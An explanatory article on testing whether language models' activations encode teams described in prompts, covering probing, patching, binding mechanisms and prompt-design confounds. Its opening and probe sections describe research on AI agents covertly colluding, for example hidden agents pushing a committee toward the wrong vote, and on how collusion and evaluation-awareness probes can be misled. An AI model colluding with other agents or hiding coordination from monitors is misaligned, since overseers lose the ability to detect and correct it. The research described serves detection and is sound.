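# Testing whether language models represent the groups and coalitions a prompt describes

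## What it means for a model to represent who belongs with whom

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. To do this, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and reworks that list many times. Suppose the prompt is "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob. Team Beta consists of Carol and Dave." A human reader understands that these are two pairs of people. The question is whether the numbers the model computes for the four names fall into the same two pairs, and what it would mean if they did.

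Whether models represent alliances matters partly for practical reasons. Developers now run several language models together as agents, programs that exchange messages and take actions, and some of these agents might coordinate in ways that nobody approved. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for such collusion in activations because the messages can contain so little evidence of it. In one of their test environments, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes contained any open mention of the coordination. The question also bears on a debate about world models, meaning internal models of how the world works. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who concluded from work on Othello-GPT (a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello) that language models do build world models and so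 understand the world to some extent. Alliances are a convenient test case because a prompt can set them up in two sentences.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026), the source of the prompt above, ran the test at one layer of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and found that the activations split along the described teams. No other published study appears to have run the same test. Judging the result therefore requires related work on how models link names to facts and on what classifiers trained on activations detect.

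### Which kind of group

In the four-person prompt, a single model processes a single text once. Alice and Bob are positions in that text. They have no goals and exchange no messages, and the grouping is the division into teams that the text states or implies.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote, while a hidden subset follows a private instruction to push the wrong option. Unlike the members of a group described in a prompt, each of these agents has its own context and activations, and the group exists through what the agents do. Even in such systems, structure in the activations need not come from the interaction. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines four agents that pass each other activations instead of text. Each agent's role was recoverable almost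 perfectly, but a signal for whether the answer was correct was just as strong in a single agent working alone.

Berg and colleagues studied both kinds. In half of their paper, they train small networks that earn rewards for coordinating; in the other half, they use the four names. They apply the word "coalition" to both, defining it as a subset whose activations depend more on each other than on the rest. The same mathematics applies in both cases, but the interpretation does not carry over, as they warn. A clean split between Alice's team and Carol's is no evidence that the same method would detect two colluding agents.

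A model may also group names by demographic category. Alice and Carol are usually women's names and Bob and Dave usually men's, so a model may well separate them by gender whatever the prompt contains. The model learns such associations in training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed while it runs. A team invented for one prompt cannot be in the weights. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) makes this point about a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Because the prompt creates the link between person and place, the model has to hold it in its activations. An experimenter who always puts Alice and Carol on the same team could easily mistake the gender association for a representation of the team.

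### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Short names are often single tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, each of the four names is a single token, so there is one obvious place to look for each person.

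Every token starts out as a vector, a fixed list of numbers learned in training, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two contributions. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward part processes the token's own vector. The layer adds both results to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a sum, which for the token at position $i$ becomes

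$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,i}$ is what attention adds and $m_{\ell,i}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. An activation (some papers write "hidden state") is one such vector: one token, at one layer. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the single word "Bob" yields 28 activations after the starting vector.

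Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer removes it. The activation at "Bob" halfway up the stack may therefore combine the name itself, something about the sentence's grammar, and information that attention has copied from earlier words. Team membership, if it is there at all, is mixed in with this other information.

Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A later "baseball" would not affect the vector, because attention in these models gives the token at position $i$ information only from positions $j \le i$, in the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025).

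In the sentences "Alice and Bob are on the same team" and "Alice and Bob are on different teams", the activations at both names are identical at every layer, because the words that differ come after the names. No measurement at the names can therefore distinguish the two sentences. The same problem affects a prompt that Berg and colleagues give as an example of a group without subgroups, "Alice, Bob, Carol, and Dave all form one unified team". The activations at the four names cannot reflect the words that follow "Dave". In the prompt about Team Alpha, the label comes first, so the activations at both members' names can carry information about it. Bob's activation can also carry information about Alice, but not the reverse.

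### Reading and intervening

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who ran Llama-3-8B on true and false statements and trained a linear classifier (one that separates two classes with a flat boundary) on the activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. With some pre-processing, the classifier used layer 12 activations to classify unambiguous truths and lies in a test set with 94% accuracy. A probe for teams would work the same way, but would learn to predict "same team" or "different team".

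Clustering does not require the researcher to specify the correct groups in advance. For the four people, a researcher can measure how strongly the activations for each pair depend on each other across many prompts, divide the four where the dependence is weakest, and then check whether the division matches the teams in the text. Berg and colleagues used this method.

Neither method changes the model's computation. To find out whether part of an activation matters, a researcher has to change it and observe the output. Ablation does this by removing or suppressing a component. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it normally answered "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features that represent Dallas (pushing them below zero, a stronger intervention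 than deleting them), the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The replacement is more informative than the suppression because many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong, but few changes would produce "Sacramento" specifically.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30b on two of their prompts, which named different people and countries. They then copied the activations at one country's token from the second run into the first, holding the activations at the first prompt's other tokens fixed. When asked about the person originally paired with that country, the model now favoured the answer that fitted the new country, while its answer about the other person stayed the same.

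For teams, the equivalent test would be to take the activations at "Bob" from a prompt that puts him with Carol, insert them into a prompt that puts him with Alice, and ask who his teammate is. If the answer switched to Carol, that would be good evidence that the model relies on information stored at "Bob". An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the grouping at another token or work it out from the earlier text only when asked.

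### Four claims

"The model represents the teams" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for the next.

1. An observer can recover the grouping from the activations.
2. The observer can do so because of what the text means, and not because of its surface.
3. The model uses the grouping when it produces its output.
4. The model understands the social situation.

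Recovering the teams from a model's activations is easy if any decoder is allowed. The model computes its activations from a text that states the teams, so a powerful enough decoder with access to all the activations could reconstruct the text and read off the answer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", makes a similar point about the eye. The retina's output contains information about which objects are in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. The review therefore distinguishes the information in a state from the format of that information. Recovering the teams is informative when the decoder is simple and limited to a specific place, such as a linear probe restricted to the name tokens.

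The surface features of the text are the harder problem. In the prompt about Team Alpha, Alice and Bob appear close together, in one sentence, after the same label. A thank-you note that describes no teams, but mentions Alice and Bob in its first sentence and Carol and Dave in its second, shares most of those features. If attention copies a little information about each name into the representation of the next, the same two pairs will show up in the model's representations of both texts.

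Mohsin and Rahman show how badly this kind of thing can mislead. A probe learns whatever differs between the two sets of examples it is trained on, and in earlier work on collusion every colluder had received an instruction to collude while no honest agent had. So they added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random colluder above a random refuser, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe recipe of Rose and colleagues scored 0.46. A new probe, trained with refusers among its examples, reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 once Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private exchange from the context. Most of what it had picked up was the wording of the agent's orders. (A probe trained on agents that chose freely under identical prompts still managed 0.73 without the instruction, so the decision did leave some trace.)

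Surface form and meaning are also hard to separate cleanly. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that activations encode the order in which a text mentions people and things, and that altering this order information changes which attribute the model assigns to whom. It argues that Feng and Steinhardt, who found that shifting the positions of names made little difference, missed the order information inside the activations themselves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds two other ways a model might retrieve the right partner, one through the queried name and one through a pointer to the answer itself. Order of mention may therefore be both a nuisance for the experimenter and part of how the model keeps the pairs straight. An experiment can still test whether the recovered grouping follows the described relations when order and distance vary.

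Showing that a model uses information requires intervening on its activations. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can contain relevant information in an easily readable format without affecting anything downstream. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from the philosopher Harding that make the same distinction: the activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform a task. A finding of use on one task may not extend to another, because a model might use the teams to answer "Who works with Bob?" but ignore them when it continues the story. Berg and colleagues measured statistical dependence in Qwen3-0.6B and did not intervene, so their result bears on recovery and, through their controls, on meaning, but does not show whether the model uses the information.

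Understanding requires still more. A model could pass the patching test on Bob's teammate and still have no tendency to infer that a secret Carol tells Dave is more likely to stay within their team than to reach Alice. Ng concedes, in the passage that *Beyond World Models* quotes, that there is "no widely agreed-upon, scientific test" for understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework in which a system can count as understanding on one account, because it performs well, but not on another, because its internal model is poor.

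They also describe a dispute that shows how hard it is to interpret a single failure. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a standard puzzle, in which a mislabelled bag misleads a person, and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the person, which Ullman took as a sign that language models probably lack a grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many such errors disappear once the text spells out that the person can see through the bag. That would mean the errors came more from not inferring that the person could see inside than from misunderstanding beliefs. A model that sorted Alice's team correctly but then got the secret wrong would be just as hard to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think findings about internal mechanisms do count against the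 view that these models merely imitate, but only once someone has said what understanding consists of, which a split between four names cannot tell us.

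## Writing prompts that state, imply, change or omit a grouping

If a model's activations separate Alice's team from Carol's on a single prompt, the cause could be the teams, the names, the sentence order or the word "Team". Berg and colleagues therefore wrote several kinds of text about the same four people and predicted how the activations should split for each kind. They generated 200 prompts per condition from templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for names).

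Four people can be split into two even groups in three ways, and one person can be set apart from the rest in four ways. With only seven possible splits, a single match with the described grouping is weak evidence, so the test should check whether the split changes when the described relations change.

| Condition | Relations in the text | Predicted split | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|---|
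| Two labelled teams | Alice and Bob are Team Alpha; Carol and Dave are Team Beta | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave | The four activations have no structure to find |
| One team | All four belong together | None that recurs | The method yields the same split for any text |
| Implied teams | Alice and Bob exchange work; so do Carol and Dave | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave | The split depends on team labels |
| Reassignment | Alice now works with Dave, and Carol with Bob | Alice, Dave / Bob, Carol | The original teams persist |
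| Aligned | Labels and interactions both pair Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave | None; this is the reference for the next two rows |
| Dissociated | Same labels, but Alice works with Carol while Bob and Dave work alone | Alice, Bob / Carol, Dave if labels dominate; Alice, Carol / Bob, Dave if interactions do | Labels and interactions have equal weight |
| Interaction-only | As above, without labels | Alice, Carol / Bob, Dave | The interaction sentences have no effect of their own |

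A procedure that divides four people into two groups returns a split for any text that names them. The one-team prompts show what it returns when there is no subgroup to find, and Berg and colleagues expect that split to vary from one set of prompts to the next. However, the one-team and two-team prompts differ in more than the grouping they describe. In their example, "one unified team" comes after the names, so up to that point the prompt is only a list of names. The one-team prompt is also shorter and has no label before any name. Any of these differences could explain why the two conditions give different results.

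The example of implied teams starts "Alice handed the report to Bob, who reviewed it and sent feedback to Alice ..." The text has no team names, so a split cannot come from the words "Team Alpha". But "Separately" marks the boundary between the pairs almost as plainly as a label would, and each pair still has its own sentence. Berg and colleagues compare these prompts with texts in which all four people interact equally. These texts are a closer match than the one-team list because they also describe interactions.

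The reassignment test has two phases, but each prompt is a fresh run with the same weights, so any trace of the old teams in phase two must come from the phase-two text. If that text gives only the new partners, it is an ordinary two-team prompt with the roles renamed, and the model has no old grouping to override. A harder version would give both groupings: "Alice and Bob were partners, and so were Carol and Dave. Now Alice works with Dave, and Carol works with Bob." The researcher would then have to read the activations at the names in the second sentence.

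The dissociated prompts, in which labels and interactions imply different groupings, would be hard to interpret on their own. If the split follows the labels, the reason could be that the interaction sentences were too weak to have an effect in any text. The interaction-only prompts test this possibility by keeping the interactions and removing the labels.

### Shuffling the names and the order of the teams

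The example sentences pair Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, which is unfortunate because these pairings are probably common in training data. Cryptographers have used Alice and Bob as their standard pair since 1978, with Carol and Dave as the usual third and fourth participants. A model could link Alice to Bob because of this association and appear to have understood the teams in the prompt.

Berg and colleagues assign the four names to the four roles at random in each prompt, because a model may already link certain names, such as Alice and Bob or the two women's names. Any two names share a team in 8 of the 24 possible assignments, so such a link favours each of the three even splits of the roles equally often. The analysis compares roles, such as "first member of Team 1", rather than particular people.

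Random draws balance the assignments only on average, and 200 prompts can't be divided evenly among 24 assignments. A set of 192 prompts could use each assignment exactly four times with each of the two team orders, which would remove the imbalance without adding prompts.

The shuffle has a side effect. If Alice fills one role, she cannot fill another, so knowing one name reduces the uncertainty about the rest. The size of that reduction is the mutual information between the two roles' names:

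$$I = \ln 4 - \ln 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) The value is the same for all six pairs of roles, so it cannot favour one split over another.

The second shuffle changes which team the text mentions first, in about half of the two-team prompts. Without it, Team 1 would always come early and Team 2 late, and a difference between early and late names would look like a difference between teams. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of 20 groups of items and found that models relied on a group's place in the list mainly for the first and last groups, and in a two-team prompt every team is either first or last. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model that Berg and colleagues used. They found that when a prompt described eight characters in turn, the first one's trait remained readable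 long after the text had moved on, while most later characters' traits faded.

Neither shuffle separates teammates' names. In "Alice and Bob", the two names are next to each other whoever the teammates are and whichever team comes first. Of the four possible cross-team pairs, only the last member of the first team and the first member of the second are next to each other. If every template follows this pattern, two teammates are adjacent in 100% of prompts, and two members of different teams are adjacent in 25%.

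That gap matters if a name's activation contains traces of the name before it, and there is good reason to think it does. Bogdan and Lindsey gave each of their eight characters one of 15 traits and trained a probe to read the traits from the full stops in the descriptions. Each full stop encoded the current character's trait and also, in a largely different direction, the previous character's. The characters were listed without teams. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-0.6B, where overall accuracy rose from 28.7% to 44.1% when the probe could use two separate encodings of the traits instead of one. These results concern traits read from full stops, so they do not prove that names carry the same traces. But if names do, shuffling them from prompt to prompt would make the activations of two teammates vary together, because the second teammate's position would contain a trace of the first teammate's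 name. The shuffle removes the bias towards particular names, but it may leave, or even expose, a bias towards neighbouring names.

### Two people who work alone

In the interaction-only prompts, Alice works with Carol while Bob and Dave each work alone. Nothing in this description makes Bob and Dave a group, but Berg and colleagues score it as Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave, because a two-way split that separates the pair from the other two has to put those two together.

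In an artificial network, the builder places the links according to chosen groups and so knows the correct grouping, which researchers call a planted partition. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks (2016)* argues that real networks have no such known answer, and that labels attached to their members are no substitute for one. A prompt is between these two cases because the experimenter writes the relations into the text but does not set the dependence between activations. The loners show how much the written relations and that dependence can differ.

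Suppose the described collaboration were the only thing that affected the activations. Let the dependence between Alice and Carol be 1.2, and let it be 1.0 for each of the other five pairs. The average dependence across the cut is then:

- 1.0 for Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave;
- 1.0 for Dave against the other three;
- 1.0 for Bob against the other three.

A method that cuts where dependence is weakest does not favour the first split, and the graph cut that Berg and colleagues used ties in the same way. The tie breaks towards the predicted split only if Bob and Dave depend on each other more strongly than they depend, on average, on the members of the pair. Since the predicted split appeared in all five sets of prompts, Bob's and Dave's activations probably had something in common. It could be a shared phrase about working alone, neighbouring positions in the text, or a representation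 of being on one's own. The two loners would then count as a coalition by the paper's definition, although nobody reading the prompt would conclude that they were one.

Writing "Alice works closely with Carol, and Bob works closely with Dave" would avoid the problem, because the interactions would then specify both halves of the predicted split. It would also make the comparison between labels and interactions in the dissociated prompts fairer, since the labels currently pair all four people but the interactions pair only two. An experimenter who wants to leave Bob and Dave unpaired could drop the two-way split, predict only that the Alice and Carol pair will score higher than the other five pairs, and report the Bob and Dave pair separately.

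### Proposals for further prompts

The following designs are proposals, and no published study appears to have tried them on a language model. Some borrow from an experiment on people in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014). Students saw photographs of eight speakers, each paired with statements from a friendly conversation between volunteers for two charities. The photographs didn't show who belonged to which charity, so the students had to infer it from remarks about building houses or planting crops. When they later tried to recall who had said what, they tended to confuse members of the same charity, which showed that they had grouped the speakers. A computer assigned the people in the photographs to charities at random, much as Berg and colleagues shuffled names, and consecutive speakers always belonged to different charities.

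**Unequal groups.** A method biased towards even splits has an advantage when the prompt describes two pairs. A prompt about five people removes that advantage: "Team Alpha consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. Team Beta consists of Dave and Erin." A lucky match is also less likely, because there are 15 ways to divide five people into two groups and only seven for four people. The larger team should come first in half the prompts. Teams in this example also can't be identified just by which names are adjacent, since Bob is named between Alice and Carol, who are teammates, and Dave is named right after Carol but is on the other team.

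**Three or more groups.** If six people are in three pairs, a two-way split must put two of the pairs on the same side to keep every pair together. Berg and colleagues tested small trained networks with 12 agents in three groups. They counted the first split as clean if it kept every group whole, and then split each half again. The same rule would work for prompts, but if the model keeps all three pairs equally distinct, the first split may isolate a different pair in each set of prompts. An unstable split is expected when there is only one team, but with three pairs it could also occur when the model separates them perfectly. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand which splits count as correct and when to stop, because further splitting will eventually separate teammates.

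**Overlapping membership.** People can belong to several groups at once, as in this text: "The hiring committee is Alice and Bob. The budget committee is Bob and Carol. Dave is on neither." No division into separate groups fits, so the prediction has to be about pairs. Alice and Bob should depend on each other more than Alice and Carol do, and so should Bob and Carol. A variant that opens the same text with "Before the hiring meeting" or "Before the budget meeting" would test whether the dependence shifts between the two pairs. Pietraszewski and colleagues found an effect of this kind in students, who grouped speakers by charity more strongly when the sentences in the memory test drew attention to the difference between the charities.

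**A matched text without the grouping.** In the human experiment, the comparison condition used the same photographs and statements of the same length, but nothing in them implied an alliance. The match was imperfect because the comparison group read that the speakers had given separate interviews, while the others read about a conversation on a bus. Loose matching can make a probe's results misleading, because the probe may pick up the unmatched difference instead of the grouping. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity? (2026)* studies probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Its benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and its everyday prompts 113, so a probe could have separated them by length until the researchers matched the two sets. They also rewrote prompts to pair the benchmark format with conversational language and the free-form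 format with academic language.

Team prompts allow a much tighter match, because one word is enough to remove the second team:

- "Team Alpha includes Alice and Bob. Team Beta includes Carol and Dave."
- "Team Alpha includes Alice and Bob. Team Alpha includes Carol and Dave."

Both texts have the same sentence structure, with the label before the names. Their first sentences are identical, so the activations at Alice and Bob are too, and any difference in the grouping must come from the activations at Carol and Dave. A third text could keep the two labels but remove the teams: "Invoice Alpha includes Alice and Bob. Invoice Beta includes Carol and Dave." If that text produced as strong a split as the first, the split would reflect which names appear together, with no added effect from team membership.

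## Choosing which words and layers to read

Qwen3-0.6B computes more than 400 activations for the prompt about Team Alpha and Team Beta. Berg and colleagues compared four of them, one for each person, taken at the person's name after layer 14 of 28.

They used names that the tokenizer keeps whole, so they didn't have to choose which piece of a name to read. With longer names, the last piece is the sensible choice because the model has not processed the full name before then. But they do not say which mention they read when a name occurs twice, as Alice's does in their example of implied teams, and that choice affects what a positive result can mean.

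### What the activation at each name can contain

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so very different amounts of text are available at the four names in the Team Alpha prompt.

| Name | Text before it | What its activation can contain | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | "Team Alpha consists of" | Her team's label | Her teammate, or the fact that there is a second team |
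| Bob | The same, plus "Alice and" | His team's label and his teammate | Anything about Team Beta |
| Carol | The first sentence, plus "Team Beta consists of" | Her team's label and all of Team Alpha | Her teammate |
| Dave | Everything except the last full stop | The complete division into teams | Nothing that matters here |

Only Dave's activation can contain the whole grouping, so the model can't have stored a list of both teams at every name. If the four activations still split into the right pairs, the model may have marked each name with something simpler that teammates share, such as the label "Alpha". Or Bob's activation may contain a trace of Alice, and Dave's a trace of Carol.

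The implied-teams example begins "Alice handed the report to Bob, who reviewed it and sent feedback to Alice." No words come before the first "Alice", so the activation there depends on the name alone. Two hundred prompts from this template would produce only four different vectors there, one for each name. Any dependence between this activation and Bob's would have to come from the names themselves, for instance if Bob's activation carried a trace of the name "Alice". The second "Alice" follows the handover and the review, so its activation can contain information about her work with Bob. A split along the implied teams would be much easier to attribute to the relationship if it came from this second mention.

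In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment where the same limit matters. They trained linear probes on three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on. Their sentences came in sets of four, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" and the two versions in which the lawyer comes first. The two quoted sentences are identical up to the word "doctor", so a probe that reads the activation there can only guess. When the doctor comes second, the verb has already appeared, so the activation can reflect the doctor's role. A probe reading at "doctor" therefore has to guess on half the sentences in the set, which limits its expected accuracy to 75%.

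On pairs of nouns that were not in the training data, the probes scored 59% to 64% at the name, which is a better result if the ceiling is 75% rather than 100%. At the last token of the sentence, which follows all the relevant words, accuracy was about 98% for familiar noun pairs but 28% for new ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing set-up. Even so, reading a later token does not guarantee that results will carry over to new names.

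### Reading later in the text

One way to give all four people the same amount of context is to add a roll-call after the description, such as "Present today: Carol, Alice, Dave, Bob." This sentence contains no information about teams, and every name in it comes after the full description. If the order is randomized for each prompt, any two names are adjacent half the time, whether or not they are teammates, whereas in the original sentences teammates are always adjacent and members of different teams seldom are.

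Reading each name at its last mention is less satisfactory than adding a roll-call. In the implied-teams text, Alice's last mention comes after an exchange with Bob, while Carol's only mention comes before any mention of Dave. Their activations could differ for that reason alone.

Activations at a repeated name may contain useful information. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* used texts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by "Box Z contains the". It analysed activations at the second "Z" and found that they still clustered by the box's place in the original list. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced part of how this information reaches the repeated name in similar texts. When a box's number recurs in the question, attention in the middle layers retrieves information about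 position from the number's earlier mention.

Predicting the next name in a roll-call hardly requires information about who is on which team, whereas answering a question can require the model to retrieve it. A negative result at the roll-call would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks the grouping altogether.

The end of the prompt has a related problem. Tang and colleagues described the contents of seven boxes, added instructions that moved objects around, and ended with an incomplete sentence about one box. They then trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. For objects that the text mentioned, probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was 50%), but probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model seemed to have gathered what it needed about the one box but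 little about the overall layout.

If teams work the same way, the vector at the last token of "Bob's teammate is" would encode Alice but might encode very little about Carol and Dave. Two teams of two are far simpler than seven boxes, so that vector might preserve more of the layout. But Berg and colleagues' method needs a vector for each person, and the last token has only one. A researcher would have to train a separate probe on that vector for each pair of people.

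The same experiments suggest how models might handle reassigned teams. Tang and colleagues could not decode the updated contents of a box from the phrases that changed them, which suggests that the models don't keep a running record of the contents. If a prompt gives the old pairs of people and teams and then the new ones, the activations at the later names may contain the new links without any record that they replaced old ones. When an instruction removed an object from one box, the models attached a tag that suppressed the object as an answer for every box. A model might treat "Bob left Team Alpha" similarly and become less likely to name Bob as a member of Team Beta as well as Team Alpha.

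An earlier paper that averaged over several tokens, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used the average activation over the eight tokens describing a beaker's starting contents to predict its contents after a series of instructions. This was possible because attention runs in both directions in the encoders of the models, BART and T5, so activations at the opening words can carry information about later ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, activations at the opening description can't depend on the instructions that follow.

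Averaging the activations from each person's mentions would also treat people unequally. In the implied-teams text, half of Alice's average would come from an activation that depends only on her name, while everyone else would have a single activation. For a new study, the roll-call is the best main choice, with the first mentions reported separately for comparison.

### How models link things mentioned together

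A name can contain information about a team only if the model links the two. Researchers call this linking problem "binding" and have studied it mainly with simpler facts. For example, if a prompt says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that when a prompt pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the model adds matching vectors to the two members of each pair. It then answers a question about Alice by finding the country whose vector matches hers. They estimated the difference between the two pairs' vectors and used it to swap the countries' vectors. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the people's vectors, accuracy returned to at least 97% because the original pairs matched again. Some of the information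 linking each pair was at the token after the name, so reading only the name may miss part of it.

In 2024, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* found that order of mention is an important part of what such vectors contain. In Llama2-7B, pushing the activation of "Box Z" along a single direction at layer 8 made the model output the stone as the box's contents, although the stone was in the second box. A larger push produced the map, which was in the third. Some of the texts began with filler words, which changed each word's position but not the order of the boxes.

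*Mixing Mechanisms* gives the fullest account so far. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could find the answer in at least three ways:

- **Positional:** it works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from that clause.
- **Lexical:** it looks for the item linked to the name "Tim".
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

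Normally all three mechanisms lead to "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers wrote a second text with different pairs and a different question: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on this text and copied the activation at its last token into the run on the first text. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer.

| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Predicted answer in the first text |
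|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The "pie" result is ambiguous because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second question. The model might already have worked out its answer, in which case the experimenters would have copied the answer rather than a pointer. They therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not occur in the first. Copying at the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as expected if a copied pointer had nothing to point to in the first text. Copying one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could name an item absent from the first text.

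Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea", information about tea cannot reach the activation at "Tim". The model can instead store a pointer to Tim at "tea" and follow it later to answer "Who loves tea?" Likewise, in "Alice and Bob", Bob's activation could contain a pointer to Alice, but Alice's could not contain one to Bob.

The researchers found this mixture in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position was least reliable in the middle of a list of 20 groups, where it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the right one, as if the model represented position only roughly.

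They combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups selected by position, by name and by pointer, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. The first term is a bell curve around the selected position, and its width $\sigma$ depends on that position in the list. Each of the other two terms adds only to the score of its selected group, since $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for that group and zero for all others.

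On one task with Gemma-2-2b-it, the probabilities from this formula scored about 95% for similarity to the model's, where 100% means identical distributions. A version that put all the probability on the selected position scored 44%, less than the 50% from treating every group as equally likely.

### "Second clause" or "same team"

A prompt about two teams is much closer to the short lists on which position works well. *Mixing Mechanisms* notes that earlier studies with two or three groups could describe the models' behaviour using position alone. Carol's and Dave's activations may therefore share something like "second clause in the text", which they would also share if the clause were about an invoice rather than a team. This could even explain why labels prevailed over conflicting interactions in the results of Berg and colleagues, if the researchers read the activations at the names in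 the sentence with the labels.

To rule out shared clause position as the reason activations pair teammates, the prompt has to put teammates in separate clauses, as in "Team Alpha hired Alice. Team Beta hired Carol. Team Alpha hired Bob. Team Beta hired Dave." Clause position then gives no reason to pair Alice with Bob. If the activations still pair them, the repeated word "Alpha" could be the explanation. Changing which team comes first is not enough, because teammates still share a clause in every prompt. A roll-call helps only partly, because the activations at a repeated name can still reflect its original place in the order.

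More recent work complicates the idea of a single position. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give several facts about each person. One begins "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and then gives Jose's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each city encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotted along two directions, the activations formed a grid, with Jose's current home in the cell for the second person and second relation. Disturbing the activations along these directions greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

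If team members occupy a similar grid, Dave would be "second group, second member" and Bob "first group, second member". Dave would then share a group with Carol and a position within the group with Bob, and a two-way split could follow either group or position. A split by position would be a useful sign that the model had encoded the structure of the sentences but the method had picked up the wrong part of it.

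Dai and colleagues also tested whether the grid encodes meaning as well as order. They gave each person four occupations, some held and some disliked, and varied where the text switched between the two. Within the grid's directions, occupations with similar relations to the person had similar activations, and the boundary between the groups moved with the switch, which is evidence against a fixed numbering. However, their sample texts mark the switch with a word such as "yet" or "but", so the boundary could partly reflect the break in the sentence.

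### Reading links instead of comparing names

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses binding to read whole statements from activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method first identifies names and occupations at individual tokens. It then compares the tokens within a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It outputs statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

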